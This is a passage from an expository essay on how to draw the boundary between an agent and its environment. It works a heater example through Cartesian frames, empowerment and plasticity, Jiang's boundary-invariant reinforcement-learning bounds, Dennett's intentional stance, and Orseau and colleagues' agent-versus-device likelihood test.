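A more sensible rule would require both non-trivial control and non-trivial observation. Of the six, only the thermostat and the reactive weather satisfy it, and they tie. Swapping the names $c_0$ and $m_1$ throughout the thermostat's matrix gives the matrix for the reactive weather, so any score that depends only on the pattern of the matrix, and not on what the worlds are, must give both frames the same value. Their lists of properties differ, since one agent controls the heater and the other controls the day, but only an experiment can show which list is true of the actual house.

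The counts are also very sensitive to rare events. Suppose the thermostat frame gains a third column for a power cut, with a single new world in which nobody can say whether the heater would have been on. Every row now contains that world, so no property can hold throughout one row and fail throughout another. The number of controllables falls from 4 to 0, while the number of observables rises from 4 to 8. The same thing happens in Garrabrant's umbrella example when a meteor is added to the possible environments, and he responds by describing what the agent controls assuming there is no meteor. This is reasonable, but it requires someone to choose which disasters to exclude.

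Even the atmosphere, Shah's example of something nobody should model as an agent, can score on these counts. It traps sunlight or lets it escape, and the ice sheets melt or stay frozen:

$$
\begin{array}{l|cc} & \text{ice melts} & \text{ice stays} \\ \hline \text{trap sunlight} & \text{Hot} & \text{Neutral} \\ \text{let it escape} & \text{Neutral} & \text{Cool} \end{array}
$$

The atmosphere can ensure "neutral or warmer" by trapping sunlight, and can prevent "hot" by letting it escape. It controls nothing, because both rows contain Neutral. This result depends on how finely the worlds are described, so it doesn't show that the test correctly rejects a false agent. Shah also gives a finer list of four worlds, which records separately whether the atmosphere traps sunlight and whether the ice melts. With that list, the matrix has the same pattern as the heater switch, and the atmosphere controls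 whether sunlight stays in, so its score rises from 0 to 2 although the climate hasn't changed.

Both scores depend on the freedom that the modeller assumed by including the two rows, so neither is evidence about whether the atmosphere is an agent.

### Measuring control in bits

Control in a frame is all or nothing, so it is a poor measure for unreliable devices. Suppose the heater's relay does the opposite of the dial setting on one day in ten, at random. If the state of the relay belongs to the environment, the "on" row contains a world with the heater on and a world with it off, and so does the "off" row. The dial then controls nothing, even though it works nine days in ten.

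Empowerment is a graded alternative. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, describe it as an organism's potential to imprint information on its environment in a way that its own sensors can pick up again. It uses mutual information, $I(X;Y)$, which is the amount by which learning $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For a sequence of $n$ actions $A_1, \dots, A_n$ and the observation $O_n$ that follows them, empowerment is

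$$
\max_{p(a_1, \dots, a_n)} I(A_1, \dots, A_n; O_n)
$$

The maximum runs over all the ways of choosing actions at random, so it measures the most that the actions could convey. For the faulty relay, with a sensor that shows whether the heater is on, it comes to

$$
1 + 0.9 \log_2 0.9 + 0.1 \log_2 0.1 \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}
$$

A perfect relay gives 1 bit, and a relay that ignores the dial gives 0.

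*Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026), a working draft, shows that when nothing is random, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach. On a day that is certain to be cold, the switch can reach two worlds, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. The thermostat also has 1 bit, since its four rules lead to only two different results on a cold day. "Everything" has $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, and the bystander has 0. Empowerment handles noise better than the count of controllables does, but ranking divisions by it still selects the whole world as the agent.

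*The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) distinguishes potential empowerment, the amount of information an agent could convey, from effective empowerment, the amount it does convey. A working heater that its owner never turns off has 1 bit of potential empowerment and zero bits of effective empowerment.

### Plasticity and the trade-off with empowerment

Observation has a graded version too. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define plasticity as the information that flows from an agent's observations to its actions. Correlation alone won't do as a measure here, because in a feedback loop the influence runs both ways. They use directed information, which adds up, step by step, what one sequence contributes to the next symbol of the other. If the agent acts first in each step, the two quantities for a particular agent and environment are

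$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{empowerment} &= \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_1, \dots, A_i;\ O_i \mid O_1, \dots, O_{i-1}) \\
\text{plasticity} &= \sum_{i=2}^{n} I(O_1, \dots, O_{i-1};\ A_i \mid A_1, \dots, A_{i-1})
\end{aligned}
$$

The bar means "given what is already known". Only information that the earlier symbols didn't already provide counts towards the total.

In the two records of 100 days, each day can be treated as a separate exchange in which the weather comes first and the heater responds. When someone set the heater without regard to the weather, the weather gave no information about the heater, so plasticity was 0. With the thermostat that worked nine days out of ten, the heater was on for 34 of the 100 days, which leaves 0.925 bits of uncertainty about whether it was on. Knowing the weather reduces that to 0.469 bits, so the thermostat's plasticity is about 0.46 bits a day.

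But mutual information is symmetric, so the same table gives 0.46 bits if the heater comes first and the weather responds. So plasticity can't distinguish the thermostat from the reactive weather any better than the counts could.

Abel and colleagues prove a general form of this symmetry. For any agent and environment, the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. In their example, two poker players are each other's environment, and Alice's play influences Bob's as much as Bob's play responds to hers.

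Their second main result is a trade-off. Over the same $n$ actions and $n$ observations,

$$
\text{empowerment} + \text{plasticity} \le n \cdot \min(\log_2 |\mathcal{A}|,\ \log_2 |\mathcal{O}|)
$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ and $|\mathcal{O}|$ are the numbers of possible actions and observations. (The paper writes the length of a window from step $a$ to step $b$ as $b - a$, which would make a single step count as zero, so $n$ here counts the symbols.) The proof rests on a conservation law, that the two flows add up to the total mutual information between actions and observations. For two steps, the law follows from splitting the total one symbol at a time:

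$$
I(A_1, A_2; O_1, O_2) = \underbrace{I(A_1; O_1) + I(A_1, A_2; O_2 \mid O_1)}_{\text{empowerment}} + \underbrace{I(O_1; A_2 \mid A_1)}_{\text{plasticity}}
$$

Longer runs work the same way. The bound holds because mutual information can't exceed the uncertainty in either sequence, and a symbol with $k$ possible values has at most $\log_2 k$ bits of uncertainty. An agent with two actions and two observations therefore has one bit per step to divide between influencing its environment and responding to it.

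Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a corridor of rooms numbered 0 to $n$, each with a light and a lever. In room $i$, pulling the lever determines the light with probability $i/n$, and otherwise a coin flip determines it. The mouse has no control in room 0 but gets new information at every step, while in room $n$ it has full control and learns nothing about the coin. The mouse can still move between rooms, and the bound allows an agent to alternate between periods of high plasticity and periods of high empowerment.

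The trade-off is related to the theorem about controllables and observables but is a matter of degree, and it is less useful for choosing a division. It sets an upper limit, and an agent may be far below it on both measures. The limit also rises when the agent has more symbols to send and receive. Csaky derives a similar limit for an interface that can carry only a fixed number of bits, and suggests widening the interface or giving each direction its own channel. Two divisions of the same world usually have different interfaces and therefore different limits, so the limits don't determine which division is better.

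Both measures also give odd results when one side is deterministic. Abel and colleagues note that if an agent's actions fully determine the environment's responses, every agent in that environment has zero plasticity, since nothing it observes could have been otherwise. By the mirror result, an agent that follows a fixed deterministic rule has zero effective empowerment. A perfectly reliable thermostat therefore has zero effective empowerment, while one that makes random mistakes can have more. Potential empowerment avoids this by considering other rules the thermostat might have followed, which is the same assumption as writing four rows for a device that only ever uses one of them.

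In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) tested agents that maximize plasticity in small simulated worlds. In a world with two states and two actions, the resulting agent had about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. The empowerment was zero partly by definition, because the best policy for plasticity was deterministic. In a larger, more informative test, the agent could enter a room where its actions had predictable effects or one where every action moved it to a random place, and it headed for the random one. Rewarding responsiveness alone favours a place where the agent can't control what happens, much as counting observables favours the bystander.

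### The boundary these measures presuppose

Empowerment and plasticity can't be used to find an agent's boundary, because calculating them already requires one. The definitions in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* start from an interface, which consists of a set of possible actions and a set of possible observations. Someone has to specify which events in the world belong to each set.

The choice of sensors can determine whether an agent has any empowerment. A thermostat connected to a sensor outside the house has zero potential empowerment, because its heater doesn't affect the outdoor temperature. If the sensor is moved into the room, the thermostat's empowerment becomes positive, even though the heater warms the room equally well in both cases. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the measure, reports the same effect in a simulated grid with a box in the middle. Every position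 had the same empowerment under one set of sensors and actions, but positions near the box had more under a different sensor configuration. Abel and colleagues call agency frame-dependent partly because an agent's key quantities depend on where the boundary is drawn.

Putting the boundary in the wrong place can also make an agent appear to have control it doesn't have. In the toy world of *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026), an outside schedule drove part of the system. Treating the schedule as the agent's own action gave 1 bit of empowerment, and treating it correctly as part of the surroundings gave 0. Similarly, if a landlord sets the timer on a heater, counting the timer's settings as the heater's options would make the heater appear to have a choice.

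In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. This criterion rules out some poor candidates, such as a jammed heater or a bystander, but their mirror result implies that it can't distinguish an agent from its surroundings. The room's empowerment is the thermostat's plasticity, and the room's plasticity is the thermostat's empowerment, so if the thermostat meets the criterion, the room does too. The same is true of the two sides of any boundary.

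## Moving the boundary and changing the level of detail

One can change the division between agent and environment in a small, definite way and check which facts about the agent change with it. Garrabrant and colleagues define four such operations on a Cartesian frame. Committing deletes some of the agent's options, assuming deletes some environment states, externalizing moves one of the agent's choices to the environment, and internalizing moves a choice from the environment to the agent. Repeating the same operation changes nothing further.

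### Committing and assuming

The first two operations only delete rows or columns:

$$
\text{Commit}_B(C) = (B, E, \cdot) \ \text{ with } B \subseteq A, \qquad \text{Assume}_F(C) = (A, F, \cdot) \ \text{ with } F \subseteq E
$$

If the thermostat commits to ignoring its sensor, only two of its four options remain, "on" and "off", and the result is the switch frame. This commitment reduces both the number of properties the agent controls and the number it observes from four to two.

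The definition doesn't determine where the modeller should stop. A thermostat wired to match the weather always follows the policy "on if cold". If we delete the other three rows, the frame describes what the device will actually do, but its agent has only one option and controls nothing.

Assuming removes columns. If the day is certain to be cold, the thermostat's four rows become $c_1, c_0, c_1, c_0$, of which only two are distinct. The switch has the same two rows, so a sensor makes no difference when the weather is already known.

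Assumptions also give a second test for observation. Garrabrant (2020), in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, proves that an agent observes a property exactly when splitting its frame into two halves, one where the property holds and one where it doesn't, and then recombining them recovers the original frame. In the recombined frame, the environment chooses which half applies, and the agent's plan must include an option for each. The thermostat splits into a cold-day heater and a mild-day heater, with two options each. Recombining them gives 2 × 2 = 4 plans, which are the thermostat's original rows. The switch splits into the same two halves, so recombining them gives the thermostat's four rows instead of recovering the switch. The switch therefore doesn't observe the weather.

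### The meteor case

Assuming matters most in Garrabrant's umbrella example with the meteor that strikes before the person is born. Writing $u$ for umbrella, $n$ for none, $r$ for rain, $s$ for sun and $x$ for the meteor world, the frame for a person who knows the weather is

$$
\begin{array}{l|ccc} & \text{rain} & \text{sun} & \text{meteor} \\ \hline \text{umbrella} & ur & us & x \\ \text{none} & nr & ns & x \\ \text{umbrella if rain} & ur & ns & x \\ \text{umbrella if sun} & nr & us & x \end{array}
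$$

Because $x$ is in every row, the person controls nothing, like the thermostat facing a power cut, however unlikely the meteor is.

Assuming there is no meteor deletes the third column, so the person again controls the four original properties, such as "carries an umbrella". (These count as eight properties, because each of the four can include or leave out the meteor world, which no longer occurs.) What the person observes does not change.

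With the meteor column in place, the person can still ensure "if there is no meteor, I carry an umbrella". *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* considers treating everything the agent can ensure as its output, which would avoid the odd result. It keeps the stricter notion of controllables because they have other convenient properties.

Nearly every real agent can be disrupted by something outside its control. Heaters lose power, companies go bankrupt and people fall ill, so a claim that one of them controls something nearly always rests on an unstated assumption that this won't happen. But assumptions make control very easy to obtain. Making an assumption means deleting columns from the frame, and deleting a column can never reduce what an agent controls. If two rows of a frame differ, they differ in some column, so assuming that column gives the agent control over something.

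Shah's atmosphere gains control in this way. It controlled nothing in the version with three worlds, but if we assume that the ice melts, it controls whether the climate is hot or neutral. Only agents like the bystander, whose rows are all the same, never gain control from an assumption. A claim about control is therefore more useful when it states its assumption, as in "the dial controls the heater, assuming the relay works", because a critic can then ask how often the relay works. A frame has no probabilities, so answering that question requires other evidence.

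### Handing a choice to the environment

Externalizing moves part of the agent's own decision outside it. The modeller first sorts the agent's options into groups. The environment then chooses the group, and the agent chooses one option from each group in advance, to be used if that group comes up. If $q$ is such a plan, $p$ a group and $e$ an old environment state, the resulting world is

$$
q \star (p, e) = q(p) \cdot e
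$$

Suppose a landlord takes over the thermostat's cold-day setting and leaves the mild-day setting to the resident. The options "on" and "on if cold" form one group, since both heat the room on a cold day. "Off" and "on if mild" form the other. The resident's frame is

$$
\begin{array}{l|cccc} & \text{landlord on,} & \text{landlord on,} & \text{landlord off,} & \text{landlord off,} \\ & \text{cold day} & \text{mild day} & \text{cold day} & \text{mild day} \\ \hline \text{mild days: on} & c_1 & m_1 & c_0 & m_1 \\ \text{mild days: off} & c_1 & m_0 & c_0 & m_0 \\ \text{mild days: copy landlord} & c_1 & m_1 & c_0 & m_0 \\ \text{mild days: do the opposite} & c_1 & m_0 & c_0 & m_1 \end{array}
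$$

The last two rows exist because externalizing lets the remaining agent respond to the choice it has given up. Every row contains both $c_1$ and $c_0$, so the resident controls nothing, whereas the whole thermostat controlled four properties. The number of observables rises from four to eight, but most of the added ones are trivial, as in the meteor case, because the resident has no influence on cold days and can trivially satisfy any condition about them. If we assume a mild day, the resident controls the heater again.

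The landlord controls nothing either, because whichever setting he picks, a mild day may come, and then the resident decides. Together, though, the two agents control everything the thermostat controlled.

Shah gives a simpler example of this in the Alignment Newsletter. Alice and Bob can each press a button, and the worlds record only whether someone pressed it. Alice can ensure a press, but she can't prevent one because Bob may press the button. Together they can ensure or prevent a press. We can't work out the team's frame from Alice's and Bob's separate frames, because each records only that someone else might press the button, and that could be a third person. If the worlds record who pressed it, we can. Someone looking for the agent in a company may likewise find that the company passes the control test for some outcome even though every member fails it.

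Garrabrant and colleagues call agents like Alice and the landlord multiplicative subagents, because each makes part of a joint choice. The switch is an additive subagent of the thermostat, because it has some of the thermostat's options and faces the same environment.

Combining agents additively, so that the new agent can choose between their two frames, can also create control that neither had. Garrabrant originally claimed that it could not, but Ramana Kumar gave a counterexample in the comments with two small frames. One agent could ensure a property but not prevent it, and the other could prevent it but not ensure it. An agent who can choose between the frames can do either, and therefore controls the property, so Garrabrant withdrew the claim.

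The externalized choice can be one the agent made earlier. If the resident fixed the cold-day setting last October, the same matrix describes the resident today. Shah explains how the theory uses this to represent time. The frame after $T$ moves is the original frame with the first $T$ moves externalized. By the third move of a chess game, Alice no longer controls her first two moves, but she can now observe Bob's.

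### Taking a choice back

Internalizing is the mirror image of externalizing: transpose the frame, externalize, and transpose back. It can connect the six heater frames:

| Starting frame | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | commit to "on" and "off" | Switch |
| Switch | internalize the day | Everything |
| Everything | externalize the day | Thermostat |
| Everything | externalize the heater's state | Reactive weather |
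| Reactive weather | commit to "cold" and "mild" | Weather |
| Thermostat | externalize the heater's state | Bystander |

The second and third rows show that internalizing and externalizing are not inverses. Internalizing the day gives the switch a choice of weather, so it becomes "everything". Externalizing the day again returns the weather to the environment, but the agent now has a plan for each kind of day, which makes it the thermostat. Applying the same two operations to the thermostat leaves it unchanged. Shah notes that this gives another definition of observation: an agent observes a property if internalizing and then externalizing it restores the original frame.

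Internalizing the bystander's four environment states also produces "everything", so there is a route from any of the six frames to any other. Being able to reach a division is therefore no reason to prefer it. Whether the agent could really take over a choice depends on the house.

### Comparing agents with morphisms

A morphism is a way of using one agent in place of another. From a frame $C = (A, E, \cdot)$ to a frame $D = (B, F, \star)$ over the same worlds, it consists of two functions, $g : A \to B$ and $h : F \to E$, such that

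$$
a \cdot h(f) = g(a) \star f \quad \text{for every } a \in A \text{ and } f \in F
$$

The function $g$ translates each option of the first agent into an option of the second. The function $h$ translates each possible environment of the second agent into a possible environment of the first. The condition requires that the first agent's option, combined with the translated environment, gives the same world as the translated option combined with the second agent's environment.

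One morphism from the switch to the thermostat sends "on" to "on", "off" to "off" and each kind of weather to itself. If there is a morphism from $C$ to $D$, then $D$ can ensure whatever $C$ can. Suppose option $a$ keeps the world inside a property $S$ in every environment state of $C$. Then $g(a) \star f$ equals $a \cdot h(f)$, which is in $S$ for every $f$, so $g(a)$ ensures $S$ in $D$. The same argument shows that $D$ can prevent whatever $C$ can, and so can control whatever $C$ can.

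No morphism runs back from the thermostat to the switch, because the thermostat controls "match" and the switch doesn't. Over all six frames, morphisms give two chains:

$$
\text{bystander} \to \text{switch} \to \text{thermostat} \to \text{everything}
$$

$$
\text{bystander} \to \text{weather} \to \text{reactive weather} \to \text{everything}
$$

There is no morphism in either direction between the middle of one chain and the middle of the other, because only the heater agents control whether the heater is on and only the weather agents control whether the day is cold. The thermostat and the reactive weather have power over different things, so neither can substitute for the other. This comparison improves on counting, which gave them the same score and so made them look equally powerful.

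Morphisms still don't determine which division to use, because the strongest agent is again the one that includes the whole world. They also reflect little of what an agent can observe, since the bystander is at the bottom of both chains but observes all 16 properties.

### Merging possible worlds

These operations all keep the same four worlds. Changing the level of detail keeps the rows and columns but replaces the world in each entry. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes this as applying a function to every entry of the matrix that maps each detailed world to a coarser one.

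Suppose someone cares only about comfort. A cold day with the heater off is too cold, and a mild day with the heater on is too hot. The other two worlds, a cold day with the heater on and a mild day with it off, are both right. The four worlds become three, and the thermostat's frame becomes

$$
\begin{array}{l|cc} & \text{cold} & \text{mild} \\ \hline \text{on} & \text{right} & \text{too hot} \\ \text{off} & \text{too cold} & \text{right} \\ \text{on if cold} & \text{right} & \text{right} \\ \text{on if mild} & \text{too cold} & \text{too hot} \end{array}
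$$

The third row ensures "right" and the fourth prevents it, so the thermostat controls comfort. Three worlds have eight properties, and the same check on all six frames gives:

| Agent | Controls "right"? | Number controllable | Number observable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | no | 0 | 2 |
| Thermostat | yes | 2 | 2 |
| Weather | no | 0 | 2 |
| Reactive weather | yes | 2 | 2 |
| Everything | yes | 6 | 2 |
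| Bystander | no | 0 | 8 |

The switch controlled two properties before and now controls none, although the switch itself has not changed. It can rule out "too cold" by staying on or "too hot" by staying off, but whether the room is comfortable depends on the day.

Merging worlds has also made some divisions identical. Exchanging the two rows of the coarse switch frame and then its two columns gives the coarse weather frame. The thermostat and reactive weather frames coincide in the same way, so six frames have become four. A person who records only comfort can't express the difference between a heater that follows the weather and weather that follows a heater, whereas in the detailed description those two frames at least had different lists of controllables.

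The thermostat's observables fall from four to two because we can no longer state the property "the day is cold". The world "right" covers both a cold day and a mild one. So what an agent observes depends on the level of description, but in this case only because the coarser description leaves out the weather.

Adding detail can also remove an observable, which is more surprising because the property can still be stated. Suppose the thermostat has a small lamp that lights whenever it uses its sensor, and let the worlds record the lamp. There are now eight worlds, and "the day is cold" is a set of four of them. To observe it, the thermostat needs an option that gives exactly the same world as "on" if the day is cold and as "off" if it is mild. "On if cold" no longer qualifies, because on a cold day it heats the room with the lamp lit, while "on" heats the room with the lamp dark. The thermostat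 can therefore no longer observe the weather, even though the lamp affects nothing else. If we stop recording the lamp, the thermostat can observe the weather again.

By contrast, if a property can be stated at both levels, an agent controls it at both or at neither, because a row lies inside the property in the detailed matrix exactly when it does in the coarse one. For example, "right" is the old property "match" under another name, and the same three agents control it in both descriptions.

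A complete physical description would not settle what a system observes. Real devices draw a little more current or run a little warmer when they follow a rule than when they hold a fixed setting. If a description included every such difference, very few conditional options would copy their originals exactly, and most ordinary sensing would fail the test. A thermostat observes the weather only in a description that includes the weather but leaves out the thermostat's inner workings.

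### Which results survive a moved boundary

Jiang found that in reinforcement learning, the optimal value function (the value function of the best possible behaviour) can change when a processing step moves across the agent-environment boundary. Jiang's main example is a video-game player that shrinks each screen image before a neural network estimates its value. Moving the shrinking step from the agent to the environment changes the "state" from the full image to the shrunken one.

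Jiang's smallest example can be restated with a heater. Cold and mild days are equally common, and the heater has only one possible action, which earns a reward of 1 on a cold day and 0 on a mild day. The learner doesn't distinguish cold days from mild ones, and its only candidate value function predicts 0.5 for both. If the step that discards the weather belongs to the environment, the environment has one state with an average reward of 0.5, and the prediction is right. If that step belongs to the agent, the environment has two states with true values 1 and 0, and the prediction is wrong in both, with an average squared error of 0.25.

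A standard theorem guarantees that the learned behaviour earns at least the best possible reward minus twice the square root of that error (with unlimited data and in this simple case). The guarantee is therefore

$$
0.5 - 2\sqrt{0} = 0.5 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 0.5 - 2\sqrt{0.25} = -0.5
$$

depending on which side of the line the step falls. The heater earns 0.5 on average in both cases, since it has only one thing it can do.

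To remove this dependence, Jiang re-analyses fitted Q-iteration, an algorithm that learns from a fixed log of past steps. It starts with an arbitrary estimate of how good each action is in each state. For every step in the log, it adds the reward received to the current estimate of the best next action's discounted value. It then fits a new function to these totals and repeats. The usual proof assumes that the set of functions available for fitting contains the exact result of every update in every state, and whether this assumption holds depends on how the state is defined.

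Jiang allows the proof to refer to states only through the numbers that the candidate functions return, averaged over data the system could naturally produce. A candidate function returns the same number for a logged image whether we describe the function as taking the full image or the shrunken one. Moving the boundary therefore doesn't change these averages. In the heater example, the prediction of 0.5 has the correct average, so it is acceptable under both descriptions, and the guarantee is 0.5 under both.

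For the full algorithm, the new assumption is that every candidate has an update within the set that is correct on average, under every distribution of situations that the relevant policies can produce, and that least-squares fitting can identify it. From this Jiang derives a function $f^\star$ to take the place of the optimal value function, and proves that the policy $\hat{\pi}$ learned after $k$ rounds satisfies

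$$
v^{\hat{\pi}} \ \ge\ v^{\pi_{f^\star}} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\sqrt{C\epsilon}}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^k V_{\max}\right)
$$

Here $v$ is the expected total reward of a policy, and $\pi_{f^\star}$ is the policy that picks the action with the highest $f^\star$ value. The discount $\gamma$ is below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The fitting error in each round is $\epsilon$, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward, and $C$ is larger when the log covers the relevant situations poorly. With accurate fits and many rounds, the learned policy does about as well as $\pi_{f^\star}$.

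The theorem doesn't compare the learner with the best possible policy, because which policy is best also depends on the boundary. An agent that receives the full image may be able to do things that an agent with the shrunken image can't. The expected reward of a particular policy from the start of a run doesn't depend on the boundary, and anyone can estimate it by running the policy many times and averaging the results.

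Practical problems can arise when two systems draw the boundary differently. Some planning programs rewind a game by restoring a copy of the computer's whole memory, including the state of its random-number generator. The game is deterministic for such a planner, because every "random" event repeats after a rewind. Jiang constructs an extreme case in which the planner's optimal behaviour is useless as a demonstration for a learner that sees only the screen.

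Jiang's method covers only moves of the boundary along a chain of processing steps, with the actions, rewards and logged data unchanged. It gives no reason to think that anything would still hold if the agent and environment swapped places, or if the boundary widened from one resident to a whole household. Jiang also grants that the criterion for an invariant proof isn't perfectly rigorous, and doesn't want to abandon the older proofs, whose stronger assumptions make the mathematics easier.

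A learning agent may also have reason to redraw its own boundary. In the short workshop paper *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, Gupta (2024) suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can change as the agent's control and understanding grow, and uses this shift to define building knowledge. For example, a new tenant turns an unmarked dial and observes how the temperature changes. After a few weeks, the tenant can treat the temperature as a choice and set the room to 20 °C.

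A Cartesian frame can describe this change in two ways. If its rows are all the positions of the dial, the tenant could ensure 20 °C from the first evening, and learning adds no control. If its rows are only the plans the tenant knows how to carry out, the frame gains a row when the tenant learns how the dial works. The dial and the room are the same in both frames, so whether the tenant's control has grown depends on whether an option must be something the agent knows how to do.

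## Testing whether goals and beliefs predict the system

A Cartesian frame lists only what a system could do, but people who call a thermostat an agent usually mean that it acts as if it wanted the room warm. If this description is useful, it should help predict when the heater comes on, and anyone with a record of the heater's behaviour can check whether it does.

### The intentional stance as a procedure

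The philosopher Daniel Dennett used prediction as the test for attributing goals and beliefs to a system. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) compares three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. From the physical stance, one uses the laws of physics to trace the electricity through the machine. From the design stance, one assumes that the machine works as designed and follows its program. From the intentional stance, one works out the best move, given the aim of winning and what the machine knows about the game, and expects the machine to play it. The best chess programs of the time were already too complex for their own designers to follow in detail, so an opponent's best hope of predicting their moves was to take the intentional stance. The same person can switch to the design stance to improve the program and to the physical stance to repair the machine.

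Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, sets out the intentional stance as a procedure:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further those goals in the light of those beliefs.

For the second step, Dennett's rule is to attribute to the system belief in all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation. A thermostat with its sensor in the room ought to believe that the room is cold when it is, and ought to want the temperature on the dial, so the procedure predicts that it will turn the heater on. If someone puts a hot lamp next to the sensor, the procedure attributes a false belief that the room is warm and correctly predicts that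 the heater will stay off.

This looks too easy, and Dennett raises the objection himself. A lectern might believe that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and want above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and that desire would stay put, which is exactly what the lectern does. Dennett's answer is that we already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs and desires to fit, so they gave us no new power to predict. Whether to adopt the stance is a free choice, on this view, but how well it then predicts is an objective fact. (Philosophers dispute how objective that leaves agency itself, a question to which Dennett returned in *Real Patterns*.)

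The thermostat is Dennett's example of a barely intentional system. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different equipment. The goal we attribute to the thermostat therefore depends on what lies on the other side of the boundary between agent and environment. Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat until it can see people shivering, work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and buy its own fuel. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the same mechanism could do, so its goal depends less on what it is connected to.

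### Two mixtures and Bayes' rule

We need a way to score descriptions before we can say that one predicts better than another. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of description of the same inputs and outputs. A device description is a rule that maps past inputs and outputs directly to the next output. An agent description is a goal plus the assumption that the system usually takes an action that is best for that goal.

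An observer rarely knows in advance which rule or which goal to try, so Orseau and colleagues average over many of each. Such a weighted average is called a mixture. If $x$ is the record of inputs and $y$ the record of outputs, the two mixtures are

$$
M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d\, d(y \mid x), \qquad M_g(y \mid x) = \sum_u w_u\, \pi_u(y \mid x)
$$

Here $d(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the recorded outputs under rule $d$, and $\pi_u(y \mid x)$ is their probability if the system pursues goal $u$. The weights in each mixture add up to 1. Before looking at the record, Orseau and colleagues treat "agent" and "device" as equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives

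$$
P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}
$$

Real systems make mistakes, so the model takes a best action with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ and one of the others at random with probability $\varepsilon$. The observer doesn't know $\varepsilon$ either, and averages over every value from 0 to 1 with equal weight. Suppose there are $A$ possible actions, exactly one of them is best at each step, and the system takes the best one on $k$ of $T$ steps. The average is then

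$$
\pi_u(y \mid x) = \left(\frac{1}{A-1}\right)^{T-k} \frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{k}}
$$

This calculation adapts inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a system's goal from its behaviour. Those methods normally assume that the system has a goal, but here the calculation is used to test whether it does.

In its ideal form, the device mixture contains every computable rule, weighted by length as AIXI weights its programs. A rule can consist of a general planning program plus a goal, so some device makes the same predictions as any given agent description, and its only extra length is the fixed length of the planner. If the planner takes $c$ bits, the odds in favour of "agent" can never exceed about $2^c$ to 1, however long the record is.

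Orseau and colleagues consider penalizing device descriptions for computing time as well as length, which greatly weakens this limit. But agent descriptions aren't penalized for the time spent planning, so almost everything may look like an agent. The researchers suggest compensating by doubling the length penalty on goals. They don't derive the factor of two, and a different factor would give different probabilities.

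### The grid-world runs

Orseau and colleagues tried a simpler version on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a small maze with four coloured balloons. The experimenter could make the triangle follow any path, so the calculation was based only on the path, not on the program that produced it.

The device models used the kind of cell ahead and the direction of the triangle's last move. Six kinds of cell and four directions give 24 situations, and the models learned how often each move followed each situation separately. The agent models had four possible goals, one for each balloon, and used a complete map of the maze to work out the best moves.

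Each score is a negative log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of a probability with its sign reversed. Lower scores are better, and a lead of 7 corresponds to odds of about 1,100 to 1.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Circles, for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 26.09 | 43.33 |
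| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

An observer who guesses, giving each of the four moves a probability of one quarter, scores about 1.39 per step. That comes to 34.7 over the 25 steps of circling, where the agent models did worse, and 91.5 over the 66-step detour, where they did much better even though the path was nearly twice as long as necessary. The blue balloon is hard to reach, so even a wasteful route to it contains many moves that would be surprising without the goal.

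The wall-following path shows how much the result depends on the list of goals. Orseau and colleagues note that the triangle may seem to want to avoid walls, but that a simple rule about turning at walls removes this appearance of agency. However, "avoid walls" was not among the four goals, so the calculation never compared it with the rule.

On the path that changes direction, the agent models at first did much worse than the device, scoring 92.14 against 64.49 (lower is better). They did better than the device only when Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change during the run, with a probability of $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$. A reasonable change to the agent models thus reversed the result for the same path.

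The test gave the random path a 0.92 probability of being a device. But guessing would have scored 138.6, better than either description, so neither captured a pattern in the path. The probability only compares the two descriptions with each other, so anyone who reports it should also report how well the better one fits.

These runs show that the calculation gives sensible answers on clear cases with hand-picked goals. Orseau and colleagues didn't test whether it agrees with human judgements, though they suggest doing so.

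### The heater over ten days

The heater example can be worked through by hand. Over ten days, five cold and five mild, the heater is on every cold day and off every mild day. The agent mixture contains four goals, each with weight 1/4: the right temperature (on if cold, off if mild), the wrong temperature (the reverse), always on, and always off. With two actions and ten days, the formula for each goal becomes $1 / \left(11 \binom{10}{k}\right)$.

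The heater does what the goal "right temperature" requires on all ten days, so $k = 10$ and the probability is 1/11. For "always on" and "always off", $k = 5$ and the probability is 1/2,772. For "wrong temperature", $k = 0$, and the probability is again 1/11. The mixture is

$$
M_g = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{11} + \frac{1}{11} + \frac{1}{2772} + \frac{1}{2772}\right) \approx 0.0456
$$

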